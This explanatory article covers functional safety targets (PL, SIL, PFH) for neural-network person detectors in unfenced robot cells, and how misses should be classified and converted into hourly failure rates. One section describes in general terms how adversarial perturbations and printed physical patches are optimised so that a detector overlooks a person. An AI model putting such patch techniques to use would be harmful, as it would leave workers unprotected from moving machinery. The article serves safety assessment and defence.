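# Adversarial vulnerability and failure-rate targets in functional safety: what crafted failures of neural person detectors show about PL and SIL

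## What do safety integrity targets measure, and what is an adversarial example?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with hazards caused by control system failures. The designer of a machine must show that the rate of dangerous failures per hour of each protective function is below a target, which the standards grade as a Performance Level (PL) or a Safety Integrity Level (SIL). Such targets suit relays, valves and light curtains, because their makers can count how often they break. Some machine builders now want to use neural networks to detect people in camera images. Since 2014, however, researchers have repeatedly shown that someone can deliberately fool an image-recognition network by making small changes to the picture. It is disputed whether engineers can learn anything from these crafted failures about how often a network will miss people in ordinary work.

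### A robot cell and its target

The example here is an invented but ordinary robot cell without a fence. A camera above the cell films the floor, and a neural network checks each frame for people. When the network detects someone, a safety controller opens two contactors (heavy-duty relays), which cuts power to the robot's motors.

Everything from the camera to the contactors carries out one *safety function*, which Pilz, a manufacturer of safety controls, defines as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Before building it, the designer has to write down what triggers the function, what must happen then, how quickly, and in which operating modes. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (DGUV, 2023), a guide by Germany's statutory accident insurers to the standard that defines Performance Levels, gives the full list. Here, a person crossing into the protected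 zone triggers the function, and the robot must have stopped before that person can reach the arm.

Each crossing is a *demand*, an occasion when the safety function must act. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 covers only functions with more than one demand a year. For rarer demands, designers use IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and work with a probability of failure per demand. Workers enter a typical cell several times a shift, so the target for its safety function is a failure rate per hour.

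If the network mistakes a pallet for a person, the robot stops unnecessarily and the plant loses a few minutes. If the network misses a person, or a contactor stays closed after the command to open, the robot keeps moving towards somebody. IEC 61508 distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones in this way. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates*, a dangerous failure can put the safety system in a dangerous state or leave it unable to do its job. *PFH* is the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function per hour. Older texts call it PFHd and describe it as a probability; the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 changed the name but not the technical content.

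A PFH of 10⁻⁶ means one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation for a single cell. The owner of that cell will probably never see such a failure. A company with a thousand such cells should expect about nine a year.

The greater the risk of injury, the stricter the target has to be. IFA (2017), the insurers' institute for occupational safety, describes a decision tree that asks whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. For a fast industrial arm, the answers usually point to a strict target. ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide by the German electrical industry's trade association, treats escape as unrealistic if a part moves at more than a metre per second and leaves people less than a second to get away. An irreversible injury, frequent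 exposure and no realistic escape lead to PL e, the strictest level.

The table gives the bands. The last column is plain arithmetic, for one machine in continuous operation.

| PL | Corresponding SIL | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures at the band's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 for IFA, none for ZVEI | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
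| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The two guides differ slightly. IFA pairs PL b with SIL 1, whose failure-rate range contains that of PL b, whereas ZVEI gives PL b no SIL. IFA, which uses the 2015 edition, also lists a lower limit of 10⁻⁸ for PL e. IEC 61508 has a fourth level, SIL 4, for higher risks than machinery presents.

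A PFH in band d is not enough for a safety function to earn PL d. The level also depends on architecture (how many channels the function has and how it behaves after a fault) and on diagnostics (the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself). Either can rule out a level that the PFH alone would allow. In the table that ZVEI prints for IEC 62061, the machinery standard that works with SILs, a single-channel subsystem can claim no SIL if fewer than 60% of its failures are either safe or detected, however low its PFH. With a second channel, it can claim SIL 1. There are also requirements for the design process. Since 2023, ISO 13849-1 has expressly required a functional safety plan, in which the designer sets out who does what to keep mistakes out of specification, implementation and later changes. IFA writes that if a designer neglects such fundamentals, "even the most favourable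 figures for the probability of failure are of no benefit".

### Which failures enter the number

This division of labour rests on a distinction between two kinds of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* quotes the IEC 61508 definition of a *random hardware failure* as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. For example, after enough switching, a contactor's contacts may weld together, so that it no longer opens when the controller signals a stop. Nobody can predict when a given contactor will do this, but a manufacturer can test a batch and report the number of cycles after which a tenth of it has failed dangerously. If that number is a million and the cell stops its robot ten times an hour, a tenth of such contactors will fail dangerously within 100,000 hours. That is roughly one dangerous failure per million hours,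 or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The second contactor brings the rate for the pair well below that, since the robot keeps its power only if both weld. The designer calculates a dangerous failure rate for each subsystem and adds the rates up.

A *systematic failure* has no such rate. Electropedia, the official dictionary of electrical engineering, ties it "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" in its entry *systematic failure* (2014), and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can remove that cause. IFA gives the example of two standard programmable controllers that back each other up. A surge in the power supply can knock out both at once, even if they are of different makes, so redundancy does not help. The same surge would knock them out again. The failure therefore occurs as often as the conditions that cause it, and the designer seldom knows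 how often that is. According to a note in IEC 61508, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can therefore quantify random failure rates with reasonable accuracy, but not systematic ones. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper by the consultancy exida, reports that the standards committee decided for this reason to count random failures in the probabilistic analysis and leave out systematic ones.

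PFH is defined as the frequency of dangerous failures of the whole safety function, but designers calculate it from only some of the causes. The introduction to the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), lists the design process and environmental conditions among the factors that affect this frequency. Yet the calculation covers failures such as a worn contactor and leaves out design mistakes, which the designer has to prevent through good practice.

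Software failures are among those not counted. As ZVEI points out, they have systematic causes and do not come from components wearing out. A neural network is software too, even if nobody wrote its rules line by line, and the software clause of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. (IEC 61508 is under revision, and the third edition is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page.) Suppose the network in the robot cell misses a worker in a dark jacket on a dark floor. One engineer may call this a systematic failure, and another may call it a performance insufficiency, meaning that the function works as built but not well enough for the situation. Either way, it is a dangerous failure of the safety function, and a PFH calculated from component wear in the usual way does not include it.

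### The nearest error

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, so it is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A frame from an industrial camera may have several million. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call the set of all points in this space that the network gets wrong the *error set*, *E*. For the robot cell, the dangerous images in *E* are those that show a person in the protected zone but for which the network reports nobody.

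Now take an image *x* that the network handles correctly. The distance from *x* to its nearest error is

$$d(x, E) = \min_{e \in E} \lVert x - e \rVert$$

where the bars stand for some measure of how far two images differ, such as the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points or the largest change to any single colour value. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, often only slightly, so that the model errs where it would otherwise be right. In terms of the formula, small adversarial examples exist for *x* when *d*(*x*, *E*) is small. A common limit in experiments is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. One condition goes with all this: the alteration must leave the right answer as it was. Painting the worker out of the picture does not count.

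Nobody can list the members of *E*, so an attacker has to search for one. The usual method calculates which small change to the pixels would push the network most towards a wrong answer, makes that change, and repeats, staying within the permitted distance. The search is not guaranteed to find the nearest error, so the true distance to that error may be shorter than the one an experimenter reports.

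An attacker who changes pixels directly needs access to the image on its way from camera to network, but one who uses a *physical patch* does not. The patch is a pattern, printed on a shirt or a sheet of card, that the attacker has optimised so that the detector overlooks the person wearing or carrying it. It is usually conspicuous. It covers a small part of the scene but can use any colours there, and it has to work from different angles and distances and in changing light. A patch that works stays in view for as long as the person does. ISO 13849-1 excludes IT security from its scope but warns that security problems can affect safety functions, and it is not obvious whether a printed shirt counts as a security problem.

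### Worst case and rate

Research on adversarial examples examines the worst case, asking whether a failing input exists and how close it is. A failure rate measures how often failing inputs occur. Both depend on the same error set, the inputs the model gets wrong. Ford and colleagues define *adversarial robustness* as the share of ordinary images with no error within a chosen distance, and *corruption robustness* as the share of randomly disturbed images that the model still gets right.

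One picture from their experiments shows how much the two can differ. The researchers repeatedly added random noise to a small photograph, typically moving it a distance of 2.22 from the original, and the network mistook the result for a frog in 0.21% of cases. A deliberate search from the same photograph found an error at a distance of 0.159, about fourteen times closer. An engineer who knew only the 0.21% error rate might think the network fairly stable on this picture, but would probably not want to use it if they knew only the distance of 0.159.

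For a safety function the rate that matters is the one under the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. Two made-up detectors show how it can part company with the worst case. The first fails only when a worker wears one particular printed pattern, and a single shirt in the world carries it. Its worst case is as bad as can be and its miss rate is practically zero. The second detector shrugs off every small change to its images but overlooks people who crouch behind a trolley, as happens in one entry out of fifty. An attacker limited to small changes gets nowhere with it, and it is useless as a safeguard. The operational profile can also change while the detector stays the same. If the plant hands out new overalls or the owner moves the cell to another hall, the error set is what it was, and the rate may be quite different. (A share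 of missed images is also not yet a number of dangerous failures per hour, since one entry spans many frames.)

A safety engineer can interpret a patch that hides a person from the detector in two ways. Ford and colleagues hold that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", so a network that errs on some share of noisy images must be expected to have errors close to clean ones. If that is right, and if it carries over from their digital pictures to cameras on a factory floor, a crafted failure is the same kind of error that ordinary testing counts, and the remedy is to measure the rate and reduce it. On the other view, the patch reveals what the network relies on to decide that a person is there, which no error rate measures. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) take a similar position in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*.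 They think test sets can hardly ever represent the real world well enough to yield a trustworthy error rate, and they would rather have evaluators examine how a model reaches its decisions. On their view, a network that recognises ships by the water around them does not deserve trust, whatever its score. By the same reasoning, a detector that loses a person because of a printed square was not quite detecting people in the first place, and a low miss rate last year is little reassurance. Defenders of the rate can answer that the target exists to limit how often people get hurt, so the way the network decides matters only as far as it changes the count. Their opponents reply that the count holds only for the conditions under which it was measured.

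## Is a missed person a random failure, a systematic fault or a performance insufficiency?

Suppose the robot cell misses three people in its first year. In March, a chip in the camera fails and the camera keeps sending the same picture of an empty floor, so a person who walks in afterwards is not detected. In June, a worker crouches near the robot to tie a shoe, and the network reports nobody. In September, a visitor walks in wearing a shirt with a printed patch that hides people from the detector. All three are dangerous failures, but the designer cannot use the same evidence for all of them, because what an assessor asks for depends on how the designer classifies each miss. For the chip, the assessor will want a failure rate. For the other two, the assessor might ask how the developers chose their training images, which situations they know will defeat the detector, or how many people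 it misses in a trial.

The frozen camera is the easy case, a random hardware failure. The network's output was correct for the image it received, which showed an empty floor. The designer adds the camera's dangerous failure rate to the PFH and can also install a diagnostic that compares successive frames. Noise makes live frames differ slightly, so identical frames indicate a frozen image. The processor that runs the network can also fail randomly. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, designers can use the ordinary fault lists in IEC 61508-2 for such failures. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

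A missed person is harder to classify when the sensor ages gradually. As the image gets noisier, the network begins to miss people whom a better network would still detect. The sensor's degradation is random, but which people the network misses depends on its error set.

### A fault in the design

Once training is over, a network is a fixed calculation. If it receives the same image twice, it gives the same answer twice. It would miss the crouching worker again in an identical image, and a new computer of the same type would not help. This fits the definition of a systematic failure. (The *fault* is the flaw in the design, and the *failure* is the occasion on which the flaw leaves someone unprotected.)

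The detector probably misses the crouching worker because of its training data. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a detector they built at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS to stop a robot arm when people come near. One of the situations it handled badly was a person bending down to tie a shoe. In most image collections for person detection, people walk or stand upright, and a network trained on them is biased towards those poses. The patch works because of something the network has learned that lets a printed pattern prevent it from detecting a person. Since the definition in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) allows for changes to operating procedures, the plant could in principle deal with the patch by banning the shirt that carries it.

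IEC 61508 gives such faults no hourly rate and instead grades components by *systematic capability*, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade measures the confidence that a component is free enough of systematic faults for a given SIL, provided the user follows its safety manual. IEC's draft *Safety of machinery* (2026), a proposed standard for sensors that protect people, repeats this definition. SC 3 corresponds to SIL 3, so a cell that needs PL e would need a detector with SC 3. Developers earn the grade by following IEC 61508's requirements for avoiding and controlling faults. For conventional software, that typically means writing a specification, tracing each requirement to the code and to a test, and having somebody independent review the result. The assessor examines these records and does not ask how often the software fails.

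Neural networks fit this scheme badly, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives several reasons. They have no specification in the usual sense, because the training images take its place, and these contain no explicit requirement such as "detect people who crouch". Developers also cannot isolate one safety measure from the rest. If they add a thousand pictures of crouching workers, nobody can identify the part of the network that now handles crouching, and the network may have become worse at detecting people who carry boxes. Finally, testers of ordinary software can match the structure of the problem to the structure of the code and check that they have covered both, but a trained network has no such correspondence.

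Programmers can develop and review the libraries and compiled code that run the network as they would any other safety software. The parameters are harder to treat this way. They are the millions of numbers that training produces, and they largely determine what the detector recognizes as a person.

Treating misses as purely systematic also leaves them out of the PFH, however frequent they are. The detector that misses people crouching behind a trolley, who account for one entry in fifty, misses somebody about every five hours at ten entries an hour. If the camera, controller and contactors together have a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the calculated PFH is still 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the band for PL e. Only the SC 3 requirement could then keep this detector out of the factory, and only if the developers' records revealed the problem.

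### A function that works as built

The car industry faced this difficulty earlier, when driver assistance systems behaved dangerously without having a fault in the usual sense. ISO 21448, its standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard's model of cause and effect to neural networks.

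In the robot cell, the chain might start with training images that contain few crouching people, so the network recognises them poorly. This poor recognition is the insufficiency, and it does no harm while everybody stands. Then a worker crouches to tie a shoe, which is the *triggering condition*. The network detects nobody, which the standard calls an output insufficiency, and the robot keeps moving, which is the hazardous behaviour. A wrong output is not always dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues mention a car that mistakes a new road sign for another sign that also requires it to stop.

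Abrecht and colleagues also place the printed patch in this scheme. In their example, an adversarial patch makes a network overlook a stop sign. The patch is the triggering condition, and the weakness behind it is the network's brittleness, so the patch and the crouch belong to the same class. They still insist on finding the weakness behind each miss, because two misses that look identical from outside may need different remedies. More pictures of crouching people may help with the crouch. For the patch, Abrecht and colleagues suggest training on adversarial examples or combining the camera with another kind of sensor.

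The camera that froze in March falls outside the model, which assumes a system free of faults. (An ageing sensor sits on the border. Abrecht and colleagues list sensor ageing among the reasons why the images a network receives drift away from those it learned from.)

Whether the June miss is a systematic fault or a performance insufficiency may depend on how the specification is worded. If it requires the cell to detect people in any posture, a detector that misses crouching people does not meet it, and the designer has a systematic fault to correct. If it mentions only "persons", and everyone who wrote or read it pictured somebody standing, the network arguably works as built, which would make the miss a performance insufficiency. Similarly, the IEC draft defines a loss of detection capability as an event in which the sensor does not achieve detection "within the limits of use", and the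 manufacturer sets those limits. A manufacturer who wrote "standing persons only" would have no loss of detection capability to report if the sensor missed a crouching worker, but the worker would be no safer. Kurzidem and colleagues do not try to separate the two classes. They write that systematic errors in their detector correspond to functional insufficiencies.

The classification mainly affects the work that follows. A designer who starts from performance insufficiencies accepts that the specification is incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, builds a development cycle on this idea. As Kurzidem and colleagues apply it, the developers set safety requirements, collect data, choose an algorithm, measure its performance and look for ways to reduce the dangerous errors. They repeat these steps until the evidence supports a safety argument. They also keep a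 library of known triggering conditions. In the Fraunhofer project, the critical cases fell into three groups: people partly hidden, for example by a box they were carrying, people in unusual poses, and people whose clothing made them hard to recognise, such as a fire protection suit. For unusual poses, the team chose to add a conventional motion detector that uses no AI, though it can help only while the person moves.

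No library is complete, and ISO 21448 allows for this. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to keep monitoring the system in the field. But judging whether that risk is acceptable requires some estimate of how often the unknown scenarios occur, so the designer again needs a probability.

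### A fixed network with random inputs

The network is deterministic, but the factory is not. Nobody knows who will come through the gap next, what they will be wearing or whether a shoelace will come undone. Write *s* for everything the camera records during one demand, and let *m*(*s*) be 1 if the network misses the person and 0 if it does not. For any given *s* there is nothing random about *m*(*s*). But if demands arrive according to the operational profile *P*, the next miss has a probability:

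$$p = \sum_{s} P(s)\, m(s)$$

This *p* is the probability of a miss on demand. Engineers sometimes call such failures *quasi-random*. For the detector with the trolley problem, *p* is 0.02, and it would be 0.002 in a plant where people crouch in only one entry in five hundred.

Machinery safety already treats some sensor failures in this way. IEC TS 62998-1, the 2019 specification that the IEC draft would replace, contains a formula for this. The draft has a table of limits for loss of detection capability "due to environmental interference", for example from dust or stray light, but its free preview shows only the table's title, not the values. A laser scanner that fails to detect a person in a cloud of dust has not broken, and the same dust would cause the same failure again, yet the draft limits how often this may happen.

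Statistical evaluation of this kind is one of the approaches for neural networks in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. The developer treats the network as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and tests it on a sample of inputs. This gives a confidence limit on the error rate for a given distribution of inputs, but no hard upper limit. The key assumption is that the test data resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.

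The same text recommends including more examples of rare, dangerous events than their real frequency justifies. This is sensible, but the raw miss rate in the test then differs from the rate in real use. If half the entries in a test show people crouching behind the trolley, the detector above misses 50% of the entries, and the tester has to weight the crouching entries back down to their real share to get the real rate of 2%. Kurzidem and colleagues measured a miss rate of about 0.25 on 2,520 frames, a set they had deliberately filled with hard cases, so their figure is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss somebody on an ordinary day.

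The Fraunhofer team calculated that nine consecutive frames would be enough to meet their target of 10⁻⁵, since 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This holds only if the errors in the frames are statistically independent, which in their words means that there are no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. If image noise hides a person in one frame, the next frame has different noise and may well show them. But if the detector misses a person because they are crouching, they will still be crouching in the next frame, and probably in the ninth. A designer who classifies that miss as a random error will therefore overestimate the cell's protection.

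The table sets out what the designer would have to produce for each miss.

| Miss | As a systematic fault | As a performance insufficiency | As a quasi-random failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | Nothing, unless a design flaw made the chip fail | Nothing, since ISO 21448 assumes a system without faults | Nothing new: the camera's failure rate is already in the PFH as random hardware failure |
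| Crouching worker | Requirements and training data that cover posture, records of changes, tests (IEC 61508-3) | Crouching in the library of triggering conditions, a remedy, validation and field monitoring (ISO 21448, clauses 11 and 13) | Share of people missed in a representative sample of entries, with a confidence limit (TR 5469, clause 10.2.5) |
| Printed patch | A search for adversarial examples during development, retraining, perhaps a rule on clothing | Patches in the library, and a remedy such as a second type of sensor | How often such patches turn up among entries |

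The last cell is the difficult one because a sample of ordinary entries will almost certainly contain no patches, and how often somebody wears one on purpose depends on that person's intentions.

### Is a rate for software a category mistake?

Many safety engineers would object to the whole right-hand column. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security consultancy Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a hardware failure rate describes how often a part with a known function breaks, whereas software fails because somebody designed it wrongly. Measuring software safety through random failures is therefore, in her view, technically infeasible, and also unhelpful because it does nothing to uncover the design problem. She thinks the argument applies even more strongly to machine learning. The committee behind IEC 61508 reasoned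 in much the same way.

The claim of infeasibility can be answered from software reliability theory. A failure process can look random to an observer even if nothing inside the program is random, as long as the inputs arrive unpredictably and some of them hit a flaw. Khlaaf's own example of a systematic failure illustrates this. In a *race condition*, two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. The cause is fixed in the code, but whether the threads collide on a given run depends on timing, so the user sees a program that crashes now and then. Anyone who runs it often enough under stable conditions can count the crashes and estimate a rate. The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions that engineers in functional safety already use stochastic assumptions for "proven in use" software, meaning software whose record in earlier service supports its use, and calls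 the extension to AI "a relatively novel approach".

The risk assessment Khlaaf proposes also needs probabilities. She wants assessors to start from hazards of the whole system instead of failures of its parts, and to judge each hazard by severity and likelihood. In an illustration with a language model that produces biased text, the likelihood is "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. This is the likelihood of a hazard and not the failure rate of a component, but a robot cell's failure to detect a person is also a hazard of the whole system. Giving that event a probability does not require assuming that the network wears out.

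It is a mistake to treat a network like a contactor that wears out, but its misses can still have a probability. The harder problem is that *p* holds only for one operational profile. This is also true of contactors to some extent, since their lifetimes depend on the current they switch and how often they switch it. But a manufacturer can list those conditions on a data sheet and reproduce them on a test bench, whereas nobody can list and reproduce every way a person in a factory might look to a camera.

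Khlaaf's other complaint, that a rate conceals the design problem, is stronger. A tester who reports that the detector misses 2% of entries may not have noticed that every miss was a person crouching behind a trolley. Breaking the figure down by posture would show this, but only if someone had thought to label the images by posture. Once the developers know about the problem, an assessor is unlikely to accept a low *p* as a reason to leave it uncorrected. With a worn contactor, the designer cannot choose to eliminate the problem, because the replacement will wear out in the same way.

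The three labels can therefore apply to the same miss. "Systematic fault" and "performance insufficiency" both describe why the detector missed the worker in June, and "quasi-random" describes how often similar misses will happen. A designer needs both kinds of description. The IEC draft combines them by emphasizing systematic capability and also limiting how often interference from the surroundings may defeat the sensor.

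### The standards in late 2026

TR 5469 is the most direct official treatment of the question, but it does not choose between the three classifications. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. Where a safety function uses AI, ISO/IEC consider an additional focus on systematic capability "inevitable", and in a note they refer readers to ISO 21448 for performance limits. They include statistical evaluation later in the report, as one of several measures.

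TR 5469 classifies the AI technology rather than its failures. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can supply what is missing. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out in January 2024. A second scale, from A to D, grades how directly the safety function depends on the AI. The network in the robot cell would have usage level A1, the most direct, because it triggers the stop without a human decision. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, deep learning models are "more likely" to be in Class II or III. The designer therefore has to argue that the detector belongs in Class II, where additional methods are enough, and not in Class III.

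In discussing adversarial examples, the same text separates inputs that crash or hijack the software, for which ordinary IT security standards exist, from inputs that make a correctly running model compute the wrong answer. It states that following existing standards for non-AI systems is not sufficient for the second kind. It lists generating adversarial examples as one way to test whether a model's results are stable, alongside training methods that make the model more robust.

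Actual requirements are to come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with the same title as TR 5469. A joint group from the ISO/IEC AI committee and the IEC's functional safety committee is developing it. It began as a single document, but ISO/IEC deleted that project on 6 May 2024 and registered Part 1 the same day. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The last recorded step for Part 3 is a committee draft, whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Designers will still need the older standards when Part 1 is finished, because they are meant to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN.

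Those standards are changing too. The third edition of IEC 61508 is not due until early 2027. For cars, *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO/IEC/ITU, 2026), a joint list of new work, includes February 2026 proposals for two more documents in the PAS 8800 series, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. Machine builders have less guidance. A technical report on machine learning in machinery (ISO, 2020) expressly excludes safety-related sensors that use AI, like the one in the robot cell.

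For a person detector, the most relevant of the pending documents may be the IEC draft on protective sensors. IEC circulated it in February 2026, voting closed on 1 May, and the European catalogue gives September 2027 as the publication date. The committee wrote it because the general standards offer too little guidance on avoiding sensors that cannot detect the specified object under certain environmental conditions, a problem close to that of the crouching worker. The draft does not address proven-in-use arguments under IEC 61508-2, so a manufacturer could not use it to justify a detector by its service record. Until it is published, the 2019 specification remains the version that designers can apply, and Kurzidem and colleagues used it with ISO 13849-1 to set their target.

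## How does a per-frame miss rate become a number of dangerous failures per hour?

Suppose a tester finds that the detector in the robot cell misses the person in 1% of the frames that show one, and the cell's target is a PFH below 10⁻⁶. To compare the two, the tester needs the probability of a dangerous failure per demand, where a demand is one entry into the protected zone. Multiplying that probability by the number of demands per hour gives the hourly failure rate. Estimating the probability from the per-frame miss rate is much harder, because it depends on whether the detector misses the same people in frame after frame, which can't be determined from the 1% figure.

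### From demands to hours

If a chip in the camera fails, the next person to walk in is unprotected, no matter when they arrive. The rate of dangerous failures from this cause is therefore roughly the chip's failure rate, however busy the cell is. A weakness in the network endangers somebody only when a person enters, so if twice as many people enter, the detector misses twice as many.

Write *D* for the number of demands per hour and *p* for the probability of a miss on demand. The detector then misses *D* × *p* people per hour on average, and the failure rate of the hardware comes on top:

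$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} = D\,p + \text{PFH}_{\text{hardware}}$$

This total has to stay below *L*, the upper limit of the PFH band. If the hardware's share is small, that means *D* × *p* < *L*. In terms of the probability of detection, *P* = 1 − *p*, the requirement becomes

$$P > 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, use this formula to set a target for neural networks. They base it on IEC TS 62998-1, the 2019 sensor specification, but the relation is older and more general. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a manufacturer's explanation of IEC 61508, also divides the tolerable hazard rate by the demand rate to get the permitted probability of failure on demand. Omron does this for functions that seldom have to act, but the division makes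 sense for the detector at any demand rate, because each entry is another chance to miss someone.

Suppose four people enter the cell each hour, fewer than the ten in the earlier examples. For PL d, *L*/*D* is 10⁻⁶ / 4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the detector may miss at most one entry in four million. Hardware failures at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would barely change this limit. For PL e, the same failures would use up half of the permitted 10⁻⁷, and the detector could miss at most one entry in 80 million.

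A detection must also come in time. IEC TS 62998-1 defines a "failure to danger" as one that leaves the sensor unable to perform its safety function "within the stated response time". If the network recognises the worker one frame too late for the robot to stop, the entry counts as a miss.

### The performance classes of IEC TS 62998-1

The specification defines six sensor performance classes, A to F, and sets a minimum detection probability for each. Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce these values and pair SIL 3 with class E. If the other classes follow the PLs and SILs in order, dividing each class's PFH limit by its permitted miss probability gives the implied demand rate.

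| Performance class | Highest permitted probability of a miss on demand | Corresponding level and its PFH limit | Implied demand rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | PL a, 10⁻⁴ | one a day |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | PL b, 10⁻⁵ | one an hour |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | one an hour |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d or SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ | four an hour |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e or SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ | four an hour |
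| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ | four an hour |

The figures come out so evenly that the pairing is very probably right. A class therefore guarantees its PL only up to a certain amount of traffic. A detector that just meets class D and guards a gangway with 40 entries an hour would miss 10⁻⁵ people per hour, ten times the limit for PL d.

Kurzidem and colleagues stated no demand rate in their nine-frame calculation. Their target of 10⁻⁵ is the hourly limit for PL b, so comparing a miss probability with it is valid for one entry an hour, which is also the rate implied for class B. At ten entries an hour, the permitted probability would be 10⁻⁶, and they would need eleven frames. The increase is small because they assume independent frames, so each extra frame divides the miss probability by four.

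Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate the formula with a network that measures the distance to an object. *P* is the probability that a measurement falls within the tolerated range, and they assume that measurements are normally distributed around the true distance. Class E permits one measurement in 40 million outside the range, so the range would have to extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side. A developer who has checked ten thousand measurements will have seen few, if any, errors beyond four standard deviations, so the shape of the distribution beyond that point is an assumption. If the network occasionally mistakes a reflection for the object, errors that large will be far more common than a normal distribution would produce.

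They propose the method but report no trial of it. In their comparison of five ways to align machine learning with functional safety standards, the method shares the best overall score for cost and difficulty, but they note that experience with it is lacking and that the specification is not widely used. That may change. The IEC draft meant to replace the specification keeps a table of minimum detection probabilities and another of demand rates. The committee approved the draft for registration as a final draft on 15 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's project page.

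### How many frames does one entry allow?

The number of useful frames depends on how fast people walk and how quickly the robot stops. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of at most 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the protected zone begins 1.6 metres from the furthest point the arm can reach, so a person walking at that speed gets there in one second. If the network, the controller, the contactors and the brakes together take half a second, half a second remains for detection. A camera running at ten frames a second takes five in that time.

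Assume that the controller stops the robot as soon as the network reports a person in any one of the five frames. The detector then fails only if it misses the person in all five. If each frame has a 1% chance of a miss and the frames fail independently, like five rolls of a hundred-sided die, the result is

$$D\,p = 4 \times 0.01^5 = 4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is 2,500 times better than PL d requires, so a detector that fails on one image in a hundred would seem more than good enough for even the strictest machinery safety level.

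The margin is sensitive to the stopping time. If a heavier tool makes the robot take 0.7 seconds to stop, only three frames remain and the rate rises to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is outside the band for PL d, even though the network and its score on test images have not changed.

The failure rate also depends on how the controller combines the frames. If the network often mistakes pallets for people, stopping after a single detection causes many unnecessary stops, so the designer may prefer to require more than one. If the controller requires two detections in the five frames, the rate becomes 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which still meets PL d. If it requires three, the rate is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, almost forty times the PL d limit, even though the frames are still independent.

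*Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, a 2021 conference paper on automated driving by Si, Krini and colleagues, works through a similar case. It assumes that a pedestrian detector is right in 90.2% of frames and requires detections in at least two of three frames. If the frames are independent, this raises the detection rate to 97.3% and reduces the miss rate from 9.8% to 2.7%. If one detection were enough, the miss rate would be 0.09% under the same assumption.

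### People whom the detector misses in every frame

The calculation for five independent frames does not hold for people like the crouching worker, whose posture and clothes hardly change in half a second. Suppose that the network cannot detect one entrant in 10,000, perhaps because a box hides most of them from the camera, while misses of everyone else remain independent between frames. The probability of a miss on demand is then practically 10⁻⁴, and with four entries an hour the detector misses 4 × 10⁻⁴ people per hour. This rate is 400 times the limit for PL d and exceeds even the limit for PL a, the weakest level. In continuous operation, the robot would fail to stop for someone about every fifteen weeks.

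The tester would hardly notice these people in the per-frame miss rate, which would be 0.99% instead of 1% without them. Yet they account for nearly all misses on demand, because the other entrants together contribute only about 10⁻¹⁰. Doubling the camera's frame rate to deliver ten frames would reduce this independent part to 10⁻²⁰, but the persistent part would stay at 10⁻⁴, so the total would hardly change.

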